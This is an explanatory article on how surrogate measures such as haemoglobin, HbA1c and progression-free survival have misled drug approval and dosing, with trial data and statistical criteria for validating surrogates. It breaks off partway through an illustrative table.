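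The average dose in dialysis patients rose about fourfold between 1991 and 2005, according to *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients using an*. At DaVita, the largest dialysis chain, epoetin brought in up to 25% of revenue and 40% of profits. Each further rise in the blood count takes more of the drug, so small changes in the target were worth a lot of money. The Fiscal Times reported that raising the top of the recommended haematocrit range from 33% to 36% meant about 40% more epoetin for an average patient, or $10,000 a year instead of $7,000. Amgen was the principal sponsor of the most widely used dosing guidelines, and 10 of the 16 members of the 2006 panel reported fees or research funds from Amgen or its partner. Amgen denied misleading anyone and said it had updated the drug's labelling 15 times as the evidence changed.

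In March 2007, after CHOIR, the FDA put its strongest warning on the drugs and removed the claims about happiness from the label. Eliason and colleagues say that dialysis providers barely changed their doses in response. If doctors had given large doses simply because they believed in them, doses should have dropped when the evidence changed.

In January 2011 Medicare began paying one fixed amount for each dialysis session with the drugs included, so every dose became a cost to the clinic. Dennis Cotter, a researcher who studied epoetin use, had told American Medical News in 2007 that such a change could lead for-profit clinics to cut doses by as much as half. The average monthly dose fell 49.4% from its peak. The decline began in mid-2010, when Medicare announced the final rule, about a year before the FDA told doctors in June 2011 to use only enough of the drug to avoid transfusions. Between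 2010 and 2013, drug use and haemoglobin fell substantially in the United States but not in the other countries of an international dialysis survey, according to *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects*. Doctors in those countries could read the same trials, so payment probably explains most of the fall.

Patients as a group seem to have done better on less of the drug. The American Society of Nephrology's *How Have Changes in Anemia Care Affected Patients with Kidney Failure?* (2022) describes a study of 481,564 dialysis patients, in which the share with haemoglobin above 11 g/dL fell from 68% in 2006 to 28% in 2016. After the 2011 changes, the risk of death was 13% lower and the risk of stroke 17% lower, while the risk of a heart attack was 4% higher. But a before-and-after comparison also reflects any other improvements in dialysis care over the decade, and an earlier study found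 no significant change in deaths.

Eliason and colleagues tried to separate the drug's effect from those other changes by comparing clinics at different altitudes. People at higher altitudes need less epoetin, so the new payment system gave low-altitude clinics a stronger reason to cut doses. If nothing else about 2011 affected the two groups of clinics differently, any difference in how their patients' health changed must come from the drug. In their most cautious analysis, a 9.6% cut in dose reduced deaths by 4.2% and raised transfusions by 13%.

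Transfusions increased partly because of the new incentive. Medicare paid hospitals separately for transfusions, so a dialysis clinic that let a patient become anaemic saved money on epoetin without having to pay for any transfusions. Clinics cut doses most, by 26%, for the patients with least to gain from the drug, but they also cut them by 18% for those with most to gain, who ended up slightly worse off.

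### Blood sugar and the ACCORD trial

Doctors judge diabetes control by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. A level below about 6% is normal. In the UKPDS trial of people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, tighter control (an HbA1c of 7.0% against 7.9%) reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. Heart disease is the main cause of death in type 2 diabetes, and it is more common in people with higher HbA1c, so the natural next step was to aim for a normal level.

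ACCORD assigned 10,251 patients with diabetes to a glycated hemoglobin target of below 6% (intensive treatment) or 7.0 to 7.9% (standard treatment). They had had diabetes for ten years on average, and about a third had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. Intensive treatment raised the death rate by 22%, or about one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively, and the investigators stopped it in 2008 after about three and a half years.

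Two other trials from the same period found no significant rise in deaths. The table's figures on HbA1c and deaths come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, and its figures on severe low blood sugar come from *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
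| HbA1c at end, intensive v standard | 6.4% v 7.5% | 6.4% v 7.0% | 6.9% v 8.4% |
| Deaths with intensive control | up 22% (p = 0.04) | down 7% (not significant) | up 6.5% (not significant) |
| Severe low blood sugar, intensive v standard | 10.5% v 3.5% | 2.7% v 1.5% | 21.2% v 9.9% |

Low blood sugar is the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths under intensive treatment, but *Reduction in cardiovascular mortality following severe hypoglycemia in individuals with type 2* reports that later analysis did not show this conclusively. Intensive treatment can push sugar too low, and a severe episode can disturb the heart's rhythm and make the blood clot more easily. In ACCORD, such episodes were three times as common in the intensive group. However, *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes, their achieved* reports that among patients who had a severe episode, the annual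 death rate was higher under standard treatment. VADT's patients had even more episodes without a clear rise in deaths, though VADT was small and the trials defined an episode differently. Severe episodes may partly be a sign that a patient was already frail and likely to die anyway.

The HbA1c level itself is unlikely to have caused the harm in ACCORD, since ADVANCE's intensive group reached the same 6.4% and had slightly fewer deaths than its comparison group. ADVANCE's patients started much closer to the target. ACCORD's doctors had to lower HbA1c by 1.7 points instead of 0.8, and they used more drugs, including more glitazones, a class that can cause heart failure. The size or speed of the drop, or some combination of drugs, could have caused the harm. Patients who started above 8.5% were also more likely to die, according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia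 and cardiovascular risk in type 2*. The difference in deaths could also be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.04. *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes* reports that ACCORD's investigators could not identify the cause.

The benefits of tight control may also take longer to appear than these trials lasted. In UKPDS, a reduction in heart attacks and deaths became clear only in a follow-up ten years after the trial ended. Those patients had started treatment early in the disease, so the result doesn't show that someone with long-standing diabetes and a damaged heart should aim as low. *Search for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality among people with type*, an analysis of a Japanese trial, still describes the best level as unsettled.

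### The 2008 rule and an unexpected survival benefit

The FDA had long approved diabetes drugs because they lowered HbA1c. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone, and found that patients taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. In December 2008, ten months after ACCORD's intensive treatment stopped, the FDA told companies to study the heart safety of new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of major cardiovascular events. If it could not also rule out a 30% increase, it generally had to run another trial after approval.

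The rule required only evidence that a drug was not much worse than placebo, and many of the trials showed just that. Three trials of DPP-4 inhibitors enrolled more than 36,000 patients between them, and none found fewer heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. One found more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients taking saxagliptin, a risk that measuring HbA1c would never have revealed. Critics argued that such long trials were an expensive way to confirm that most drugs were safe, and that the cost discouraged companies from developing new ones.

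The EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, published in 2015, tested empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. It followed 7,020 patients with type 2 diabetes and established cardiovascular disease for a median of 3.1 years. Of the patients on empagliflozin, 5.7% died, against 8.3% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.68, 0.57 to 0.82). That is about one death prevented for every 39 patients treated. Cardiovascular deaths were also less common on empagliflozin (3.7% against 5.9%), and admissions for heart failure were about a third lower. Rates of heart attack and stroke did not differ significantly. The following year, the LEADER trial found fewer deaths with liraglutide, a GLP-1 drug, than with placebo (8.2% against 9.6%).

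Better blood sugar can't explain much of empagliflozin's benefit. HbA1c was only about half a percentage point lower on the drug after three months and about 0.3 points lower by the end of the trial, and the survival curves separated within months. Later trials found that empagliflozin and a related drug also reduced heart-failure admissions in people without diabetes. The exact mechanism is still disputed, but a doctor choosing drugs by HbA1c alone would have had no reason to prefer empagliflozin.

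In 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance. Under its proposed replacement, companies would no longer have to rule out a set increase in heart risk. They would instead provide broader safety data, with at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including in older people and people with heart or kidney disease. A company would then have less reason to run a trial like EMPA-REG OUTCOME unless it already expected a benefit.

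The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards recommend an HbA1c below 7% for many adults, with looser goals for people with a short life expectancy or for whom treatment would do more harm than good. For patients with heart failure, cardiovascular disease or chronic kidney disease, the standards recommend drugs with proven benefit from empagliflozin's class or the GLP-1 class, whatever the patient's HbA1c.

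## Cancer drugs that delayed tumour growth without longer or better lives

Many drugs that delay tumour growth also lengthen life, but several have delayed progression by months with no detectable gain in survival. In a few trials, more patients died on the drug that controlled the cancer better. Delaying tumour growth seems much more likely to lengthen life than changing haemoglobin or blood sugar, because growing tumours kill most people with advanced cancer.

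### How doctors date progression

Most trials in solid tumours follow a set of rules called RECIST. Before treatment, a radiologist picks up to five tumours on a scan and adds up their diameters. Patients are scanned again, usually every six to twelve weeks. The cancer counts as having progressed if the total has grown by at least 20% (and at least 5 mm) from its lowest point, if a new tumour has appeared, or if tumours outside the chosen set have clearly worsened.

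Suppose the total is 100 mm at the start and falls to 60 mm. Doctors would record progression at 72 mm, when the tumours are still well below their original size and the patient may feel fine. The 20% threshold is a convention that lets different hospitals apply the same rule, and it doesn't mark when patients start to feel ill.

The recorded date of tumour growth is also approximate. Growth that occurs between two scans is dated to the second, so a two-month difference between treatments can be about the length of one scan interval. If doctors know who is taking the new drug, their hopes can influence borderline readings, so companies often have outside radiologists reread the scans without knowing which treatment each patient received. Patients who stop treatment because of side effects and then miss their scans are a harder problem. Analysts usually count them as progression-free up to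 their last scan and drop them after that, which assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed. If they were sicker, a toxic drug will look better than it is.

### Why a delay may not lengthen life

Trials miss some survival benefits because long survival after progression makes them harder to detect. Suppose patients average 6 months without progression on the old drug and 9 on the new one, and both groups then live another 24 months. The hazard ratio for progression is roughly 0.67, and a trial needs about 190 progressions or deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Average survival rises from 30 months to 33, a hazard ratio of about 0.91, and detecting that takes around 3,500 deaths, more than any ordinary trial would record. *Methodology of health-related quality of life analysis* similarly notes that survival trials need more patients or more time as later treatments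 improve.

In other cases the drug does not lengthen survival. Its side effects may kill some patients while it slows the cancer in others. The cancer may also grow faster once it becomes resistant, or patients may by then be too weak for the next treatment.

Survival results are especially hard to interpret when patients switch groups. Many trials allow crossover, in which patients in the comparison group may take the new drug once their cancer progresses. If the drug adds six months of life whenever a patient takes it, and everyone in the comparison group eventually does, survival will be the same in both groups. For this reason, the FDA recommends limiting crossover mainly to diseases with few or no other treatments, though it acknowledges that crossover helps trials recruit and keep patients.

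The Canadian cancer researcher Bishal Gyawali disagrees, arguing in *The New FDA Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Cancer Drug Trials* that crossover should often be compulsory. If a drug is already standard treatment for patients whose cancer has returned, the useful question is whether taking it earlier is better than taking it later, and a trial can't answer that if the comparison group never gets it. Gyawali also says that companies run many trials in poorer countries because later treatment there is inadequate. A drug can then appear to lengthen life even though it would add little for patients with good care. Which side is right in a given trial depends on whether the drug has already been shown to work at a later stage of the disease.

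### Bevacizumab and the confirmatory trials

Accelerated approval is supposed to deal with this uncertainty by letting patients have a drug while its maker finds out whether it helps. In cancer, companies have often sought it with a single-arm trial, in which everyone takes the drug, and a response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so shrinkage can usually be credited to the drug even without a comparison group. Survival is much harder to interpret in such a trial, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived without the drug. The confirmatory trial is usually randomised, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Companies were often slow to finish these trials, and since the end of 2022 the FDA has had the power to require that one be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

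Bevacizumab blocks VEGF, a signal that tumours use to attract new blood vessels. In the E2100 trial, 722 patients with advanced breast cancer took paclitaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug, with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. But median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.16). The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency granted accelerated approval in February 2008.

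Two further trials combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. This time the gain in median progression-free survival ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 months across the combinations, and neither trial showed longer survival. In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer approval. The maker, Genentech, appealed, and at a public hearing in June 2011 women who had done well on the drug for years asked the FDA to keep the approval. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew it that November, citing a lack of evidence that the drug helped patients live longer or better, and risks that included severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or gut. European regulators had much the same data but kept the approval for use with paclitaxel.

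The three trials leave open whether delaying progression lengthened survival, although people often describe them as proof that it did not. A pooled analysis of 2,447 patients found median progression-free survival of 9.2 months with the drug and 6.7 months without it. Median overall survival was 26.7 and 26.4 months. The hazard ratio for death was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.08. If the drug had lengthened survival by the full 2.5 months that it delayed progression, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.91, which is within that interval. The case for withdrawal rested on the shrinking benefit and the known side effects, and did not require proof that the drug had no effect on survival.

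The women who testified may have been right that the drug had helped them, but nobody could tell, because some patients in the comparison groups also lived for years.

### Venetoclax in myeloma

In the BELLINI trial, patients who took venetoclax had clearly worse survival than those who took a placebo. The trial enrolled 291 patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow that doctors track mostly by the level of an abnormal protein in the blood. Their myeloma had returned or resisted treatment. All of them took two standard drugs. Two-thirds also took venetoclax, which makes cancer cells more likely to self-destruct, and the rest took a placebo.

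Venetoclax improved every measure of the cancer. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months, against 11.5 on placebo. The cancer responded in 82% of patients against 68%, and a sensitive test found no myeloma cells in 13% against 1%. But when the FDA issued a warning in March 2019, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21.1%), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11.3%), or about one extra death for every ten patients treated. The hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (1.04 to 3.94).

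Infections accounted for part of the difference. Eight patients in the venetoclax group died of infections during treatment, compared with none in the placebo group. The FDA halted enrolment in other myeloma trials of the drug. With longer follow-up, the gap narrowed to a hazard ratio of about 1.2 and the confidence interval included no difference, so the early figure was probably too high. Patients on venetoclax still didn't live longer, although they went twice as long without progression.

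Venetoclax may not harm everyone with myeloma. Patients whose cancer cells had a particular swap between two chromosomes seemed to do very well on it, but there were only a few dozen of them. A later trial of only such patients found no significant delay in progression.

In BELLINI, venetoclax also did better on two newer surrogates, complete response and the absence of detectable myeloma cells. FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* lists a January 2026 draft on using these as grounds for accelerated approval.

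### The PI3K inhibitors

PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that cancerous white blood cells need in order to grow. Healthy immune cells use it too, and the drugs can cause serious infections and inflammation of the gut, lungs or liver. Between 2014 and 2021 the FDA approved four of them for slow-growing leukaemias and lymphomas, in several cases on response rates from single-arm trials.

The first warning came in 2016 from three trials that added one of the drugs, idelalisib, to other treatment at an earlier stage of disease than its approved use. In these trials, 7.4% of patients on idelalisib had died, compared with 3.5% in the comparison groups. The trials stopped, but the drug stayed on the market for patients with more advanced disease.

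Longer follow-up of two other drugs raised similar concerns. The DUO trial compared duvelisib with an existing antibody in 319 patients with chronic leukaemia. Duvelisib delayed progression (a median of 13.3 months against 9.9), but after about five years half the patients assigned to it had died, compared with 44% in the other group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.51. Because that range includes both benefit and harm, and many patients in the comparison group switched to duvelisib, the trial can't show whether the drug shortens life.

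A combination that included umbralisib raised median progression-free survival from 17.9 to 31.9 months, but an early analysis gave a hazard ratio for death of 1.23. The manufacturer pointed out that the ratio fell to 1.04 without deaths related to COVID-19. This is a weak defence, because the drug suppresses the immune system. The FDA now says that the main analysis should include such deaths, since a treatment may make patients more vulnerable to the virus, and that companies can exclude them only in a supplementary analysis.

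None of these results is as clear as the one from CAST, and several could be due to chance. But the FDA was worried because the same pattern kept appearing across drugs of one class, in diseases that patients often live with for many years and that have other treatments. In April 2022 it asked its advisers whether future approvals of PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers should require randomised trials. They voted 16 to 0 in favour, with one abstention. By then, companies had begun withdrawing some of the drugs' approved uses.

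### What surveys of approvals found

These drugs became well known because they went wrong, so they provide little evidence of how often delaying progression lengthens life. Surveys of whole groups of approvals are better evidence. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* describes an early survey of 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogate endpoints. After a median follow-up of 4.4 years, 18 had failed to improve survival in randomised trials, 13 still had unknown effects on survival, and 5 had improved it.

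Of the cancer drug uses that Liu and colleagues (2024) studied, 46 had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Another 10 had left the market and 7 were unresolved. The FDA converted more uses than had shown either benefit largely because a confirmatory trial can itself use a surrogate, such as progression-free survival. Of the 48 conversions they examined between 2013 and 2023, 19 rested on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival.

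Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas reviewed 791 phase 3 trials, the large randomised trials that usually come last before approval. Only a minority lengthened survival, fewer improved quality of life, and very few did both. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* gives a more detailed breakdown for 67 trials behind approvals for cancers of the digestive system:

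| | Survival as a main endpoint (39 trials) | Surrogate as main endpoint (28 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | Median gain of 2.1 months | Longer in 11 trials, significantly so in 7 |
| Quality of life improved | 12 trials | 5 trials |
| No published or assessed quality-of-life data | 4 trials | 7 trials |

The drugs in the left-hand column met the stricter standard, but in most of those trials patients reported no better quality of life. An unchanged quality-of-life score can be a good result if a drug extends life by months, though two months is a small gain for a treatment with serious side effects.

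All these surveys count a drug as having no survival benefit when nobody has shown one, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that many trials were too small to show a modest benefit. The 43% in Liu and colleagues' study is best read as the share of uses with demonstrated benefit. The share that actually helps patients is probably higher, but no one knows by how much.

The most recent survey, published by Shkabari and colleagues in *JAMA* in July 2026, covers 385 approvals between 2006 and 2025. Besides the move from overall survival to response rate, Al-Faruque reports that single-arm trials supported 12.9% of approvals in 2006–2010 and 37.2% in 2021–2025. Just over a quarter of all the approvals were accelerated. Shkabari and colleagues object mainly to the regular approvals, because these made up most of the recent approvals based on surrogates and came with none of the confirmatory trials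 that accelerated approval requires. Accelerated approval is therefore the more cautious choice for a drug with only surrogate evidence, and the FDA may rely on it too little rather than too much, as critics usually claim.

### Survival as a check for harm

In August 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on overall survival, partly in response to cases like these. It recommends survival as the main endpoint where feasible, but most of it concerns trials with a different one. The agency often used to review deaths in such trials without a formal plan. It now wants every randomised cancer trial to include a planned analysis of survival as a test for harm.

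Before anyone sees results, the company would set a threshold, such as a 30% increase in the death rate, and work out how many deaths the trial must record to rule out an increase that large. It would keep following patients who stop the drug or start other treatments, and count deaths from any cause. Large trials would include early checks to limit how many patients receive a harmful drug. If the survival data are still very uncertain when the company applies, the FDA may grant accelerated approval and decide on regular approval later.

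The more deaths a trial records, the more precisely it can estimate a drug's effect on survival. If death rates in the two groups were exactly equal, a trial with 100 deaths would give a 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio of about 0.68 to 1.48, so it could not rule out a 40% increase in the death rate. With 400 deaths, the interval would be about 0.82 to 1.22, which would rule out a 30% increase.

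Gyawali, quoted in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, welcomed the emphasis on overall survival (OS) but asked whether the FDA meant it as a measure of safety or of benefit. "Safety implies we don't want to see a worse OS," he said. The trial with 400 deaths would pass the test for harm, but a drug with no effect on survival would be expected to produce the same result. If the drug also has unpleasant side effects and patients feel no better, passing the test gives them no reason to take it.

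The guidance's effect is unclear. In Targeted Oncology's *Defining Survival* (2025), Harpreet Singh, a former director of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, says it mostly clarifies existing expectations. BioSpace's *FDA Looks To Raise Survival Bar for Cancer Drug Approvals* suggests it could make accelerated approval harder to seek. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

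### The refusal of ivonescimab

In November 2026 the FDA held ivonescimab to a stricter standard than a check for harm. This antibody blocks both PD-1, a brake on immune cells, and VEGF, the target of bevacizumab. The HARMONi trial tested it in 438 people with a genetic subtype of lung cancer that had progressed on a targeted drug. Everyone received chemotherapy, and half also received ivonescimab.

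*Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* (Leighl, 2026) reports median progression-free survival of 6.8 months with ivonescimab and 4.4 months without it (hazard ratio 0.52, 0.41 to 0.66). Median overall survival was 16.8 months with the drug and 14.0 months without it (hazard ratio 0.79, 0.62 to 1.01), but the p-value of 0.057 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Severe treatment-related side effects affected 51.4% of patients on ivonescimab and 43.6% on placebo.

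Bloomberg Law's *Summit Seeks Cancer Drug’s Approval Despite US Regulator Warning* (2025) reported that Summit Therapeutics applied for approval even though the FDA had told it that its data were too weak. The FDA refused, saying that a delay in progression without a significant gain in survival did not show that the benefits outweighed the risks. Its earlier lung cancer guidance had been more permissive. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Reiterates Preference For Overall Survival Data For Lung Cancer Approvals*, the FDA preferred overall survival data but allowed approval based on progression-free survival if the effect was "substantial and statistically robust".

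Natasha Leighl, an oncologist and investigator in the trial, thinks the survival benefit is real. With follow-up to June 2026, the hazard ratio was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.95), and it was the same in Western and Asian patients. Leighl suggested that the FDA was cautious because other VEGF blockers had delayed progression in lung and other cancers without lengthening life.

The later analysis would be conclusive if the company had planned it from the start, but the FDA treats unplanned analyses as exploratory because a company that misses its target and then looks again gets a second chance to succeed by luck. Still, the estimate hardly changed between the two analyses, and the gain in median survival (2.8 months) was about as large as the delay in progression (2.4 months).

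Trials in other lung cancers also suggest a benefit. In HARMONi-6, median survival was 27.9 months when chemotherapy was combined with ivonescimab and 23.7 months when it was combined with another PD-1 drug, according to CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026). Two weeks after the refusal, Summit announced that in the international HARMONi-3 trial, ivonescimab with chemotherapy had delayed progression by a median of four months compared with chemotherapy and pembrolizumab, the leading PD-1 drug. OncLive's *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Meets PFS End Point in First-Line Squamous NSCLC* (2026) reports a favourable early trend in survival, with follow-up continuing.

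Ivonescimab therefore probably lengthens life for some patients, perhaps including those in HARMONi. The trial nearly ruled out any increase in deaths, so the drug would have passed almost any test for harm. The FDA asked for proof of benefit, which is closer to Gyawali's position than to the main emphasis of its own draft. Still, the draft does recommend survival as the main endpoint for previously treated patients, such as those in HARMONi.

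### The case against requiring survival evidence

If the drug does work, patients in the United States will have waited longer for it because the first trial narrowly missed a statistical threshold. The wait would be far longer in slower diseases. If a cancer kills 3% of patients a year and a drug lowers the death rate by a fifth, a trial with 2,000 patients would need nearly 14 years to collect the about 630 deaths required to detect the effect. By then, doctors might well have moved on to other drugs. Chen and colleagues found that using progression-free survival saved an average of 11 months, but that average is a poor guide to cases like this.

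Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the best argument for early approval. The FDA approved it in 2001 on response rates. The disease used to kill most patients within several years, but many now have close to a normal life expectancy. In the main randomised trial, most patients in the comparison group switched to imatinib, and ten-year survival was about 83% in the imatinib group and 79% in the other. A regulator that insisted on a clear survival difference from that trial could have kept one of the most successful cancer drugs off the market.

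Early lung cancer shows how hard it is to predict which drugs that delay the cancer's return will also extend life. After surgery, researchers often measure disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The Cancer Letter's *Tagrisso increased OS in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (2026) reports that osimertinib, which the FDA approved for this use based on disease-free survival, still had a survival benefit after eight years. Fewer than half the placebo patients whose cancer returned later received osimertinib, so Gyawali's point about crossover applies, and the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on taking the drug early. Pembrolizumab did less well in a similar setting. *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC* (Kret, 2026) reports median disease-free survival of 58.7 months, against 43.3 on placebo, but a hazard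 ratio for death of 0.98 (0.81 to 1.18) at a median of more than seven years after patients joined the trial.

A patient might still reasonably choose pembrolizumab, because fifteen months without a return of cancer can mean less fear and a later start to harsher treatment. But the preference is informative only if the patient knows what the delay does and doesn't offer. Shkabari and colleagues mention the risk that patients misunderstand progression-free survival, which is easy to do because the term contains the word "survival". A patient who expects the drug to extend their life hasn't really chosen a delay in progression for its own sake.

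*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* argues that trials should have survival, quality of life or both as their main endpoints. Trials in slow cancers could then measure quality of life instead of waiting 14 years for survival results, because patients can report within months whether delayed progression has spared them pain or let them keep working. For trials that must rely on a surrogate, Gyawali wants the FDA's public table to show how well each surrogate predicts survival.

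## When a substitute measure can be trusted

Researchers discovered most of the failures so far by counting deaths. If every new drug needed a trial large enough to do that, surrogates would save no time, so statisticians have looked for ways to predict which surrogates will be reliable.

### Four ways to fail

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), by the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, uses causal diagrams to show how a surrogate can fail. In the ideal case, the disease changes the surrogate, the surrogate changes the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The other diagrams show where this chain can break.

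| Causal diagram | Resulting error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The disease causes the surrogate and the outcome separately | Changing the surrogate does nothing for the outcome | Extra heartbeats, if they only mark damaged muscle |
| The disease acts by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one through the surrogate | The surrogate overstates the benefit | Lower blood sugar, when high blood pressure and cholesterol still damage the arteries |
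| The disease acts by several routes, and the treatment blocks one that bypasses the surrogate | The surrogate misses a benefit | Interferon gamma, which prevented infections without changing the expected markers |
| The treatment affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease | The surrogate misses side effects | Diethylstilbestrol, which shrank prostate tumours and damaged the heart |

The diagrams are easier to apply after a failure than before one. Side effects are especially hard to rule out, because a new drug may have some that nobody has discovered.

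### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already defined the ideal case statistically. A measure counts as a surrogate if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

Write T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment a patient received. P(T | S) is the probability of the outcome among patients with a given surrogate value. In simplified form, the two main criteria are:

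P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Under the first, once a doctor knows the patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction. If blood pressure were a perfect surrogate for stroke, patients with a pressure of 140 would have the same risk of stroke whether or not they had taken a drug to get there. Under the second, the surrogate must carry some information about the outcome. (Prentice's own version uses event rates over time and the surrogate's whole history up to each moment.)

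If both conditions hold, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged cannot affect the outcome. Prentice needed a further condition to conclude that a treatment which changes the surrogate also changes the outcome. The treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out, for instance by raising the risk for some patients exactly as much as they lower it for others.

A surrogate meets the criteria only for the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs.

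Prentice also showed how demanding the first criterion is. Colleagues in Seattle wanted to evaluate breast screening by counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer, without waiting for deaths. Among women with no such diagnosis, the death rate from breast cancer would have to be the same with and without screening, so "advanced" must be defined broadly enough to include almost every cancer that kills. Among women with the diagnosis, the death rate would also have to be the same in both groups. This requires a narrow definition, because under a broad one screening could shift the mix towards milder cases. A definition broad enough to include almost all fatal cancers may therefore be too broad to keep the death rate equal among diagnosed women.

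Verifying the first criterion means showing that no treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, but failing to find an effect in a trial doesn't prove there is none. If the adjusted hazard ratio is 0.95 with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.30, the surrogate might capture all of the treatment's effect or miss much of it. The adjusted comparison is also no longer protected by randomization, since patients who reach a blood pressure of 140 with a drug may have started out sicker than those who reach it without one. Even a successful check requires data on the true outcome, and by then researchers no longer need the surrogate for that drug. Molenberghs (2002) also notes that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints have two possible values, such as alive or dead.

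Later statisticians did not require a surrogate to be perfect. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* defines the proportion of treatment effect explained as 1 minus the ratio of the remaining effect to the total effect. If a drug cuts the risk of death by 4 percentage points overall, and by 1 point among patients with the same surrogate value, the surrogate explains 75% of the effect. The proportion is undefined when the total effect is zero and unstable when it is small.

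A recent analysis of an Alzheimer's trial shows how much the answer can depend on the analyst's choices. *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) tested whether solanezumab, an antibody against the protein amyloid, affected cognitive decline by changing the amount of amyloid in the brain. The analysis found little sign that it did, as expected for a drug that had shown no benefit. But the width of the confidence interval varied by up to a factor of 17 between reasonable choices of what to measure and adjust for.

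### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria and still harm patients. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in 2007, and it can occur even when the treatment has no hidden side effect.

Suppose every patient starts with a surrogate value of 10 and a 10% risk of death. Values above 10 don't affect survival, but each unit below 10 adds 5 percentage points to the risk. A drug raises the surrogate by 2 units in 80% of patients and lowers it by 3 units in the other 20%.

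The surrogate rises by 2 units in 80% of patients and falls by 3 units in the other 20%, so the average rises by 1 unit (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). The 80% get no benefit, while the risk of death for the 20% rises by 15 percentage points, which raises the risk across all patients by 3 points (0.2 × 15). In a group of 1,000 patients, the drug causes 30 extra deaths. Because low values of the surrogate go with more deaths, a researcher who knew only the averages would have expected the drug to help.

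The example passes Prentice's test because the surrogate value fully determines the risk, whatever the treatment. Prentice's definition guarantees only that the drug changes the outcome, for better or worse. Here the individual changes would reveal the problem, since a fifth of the patients got worse. The problem would be harder to see in a real trial, because readings fluctuate and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

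VanderWeele (2013) identified the conditions that allow the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates them as three questions:

- Could the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

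The worked example fails on the last question, and the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST failed on the first. Researchers can be more confident in a surrogate if they can answer "probably not" to all three questions, but their answers are judgements about biology, and cardiologists before CAST might well have answered the same way.

### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers can avoid some of these judgements by looking at earlier trials. If treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more, a new treatment of the same kind will probably follow the pattern. To check for this pattern, called trial-level surrogacy, researchers plot one point per trial, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the outcome on the vertical axis, and fit a line.

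The table gives made-up results for six trials, with two versions of the effect on deaths.

| Trial | Improvement in surrogate (units) | Deaths prevented per 1,000, close fit | Deaths prevented per 1,000, loose fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 17 |
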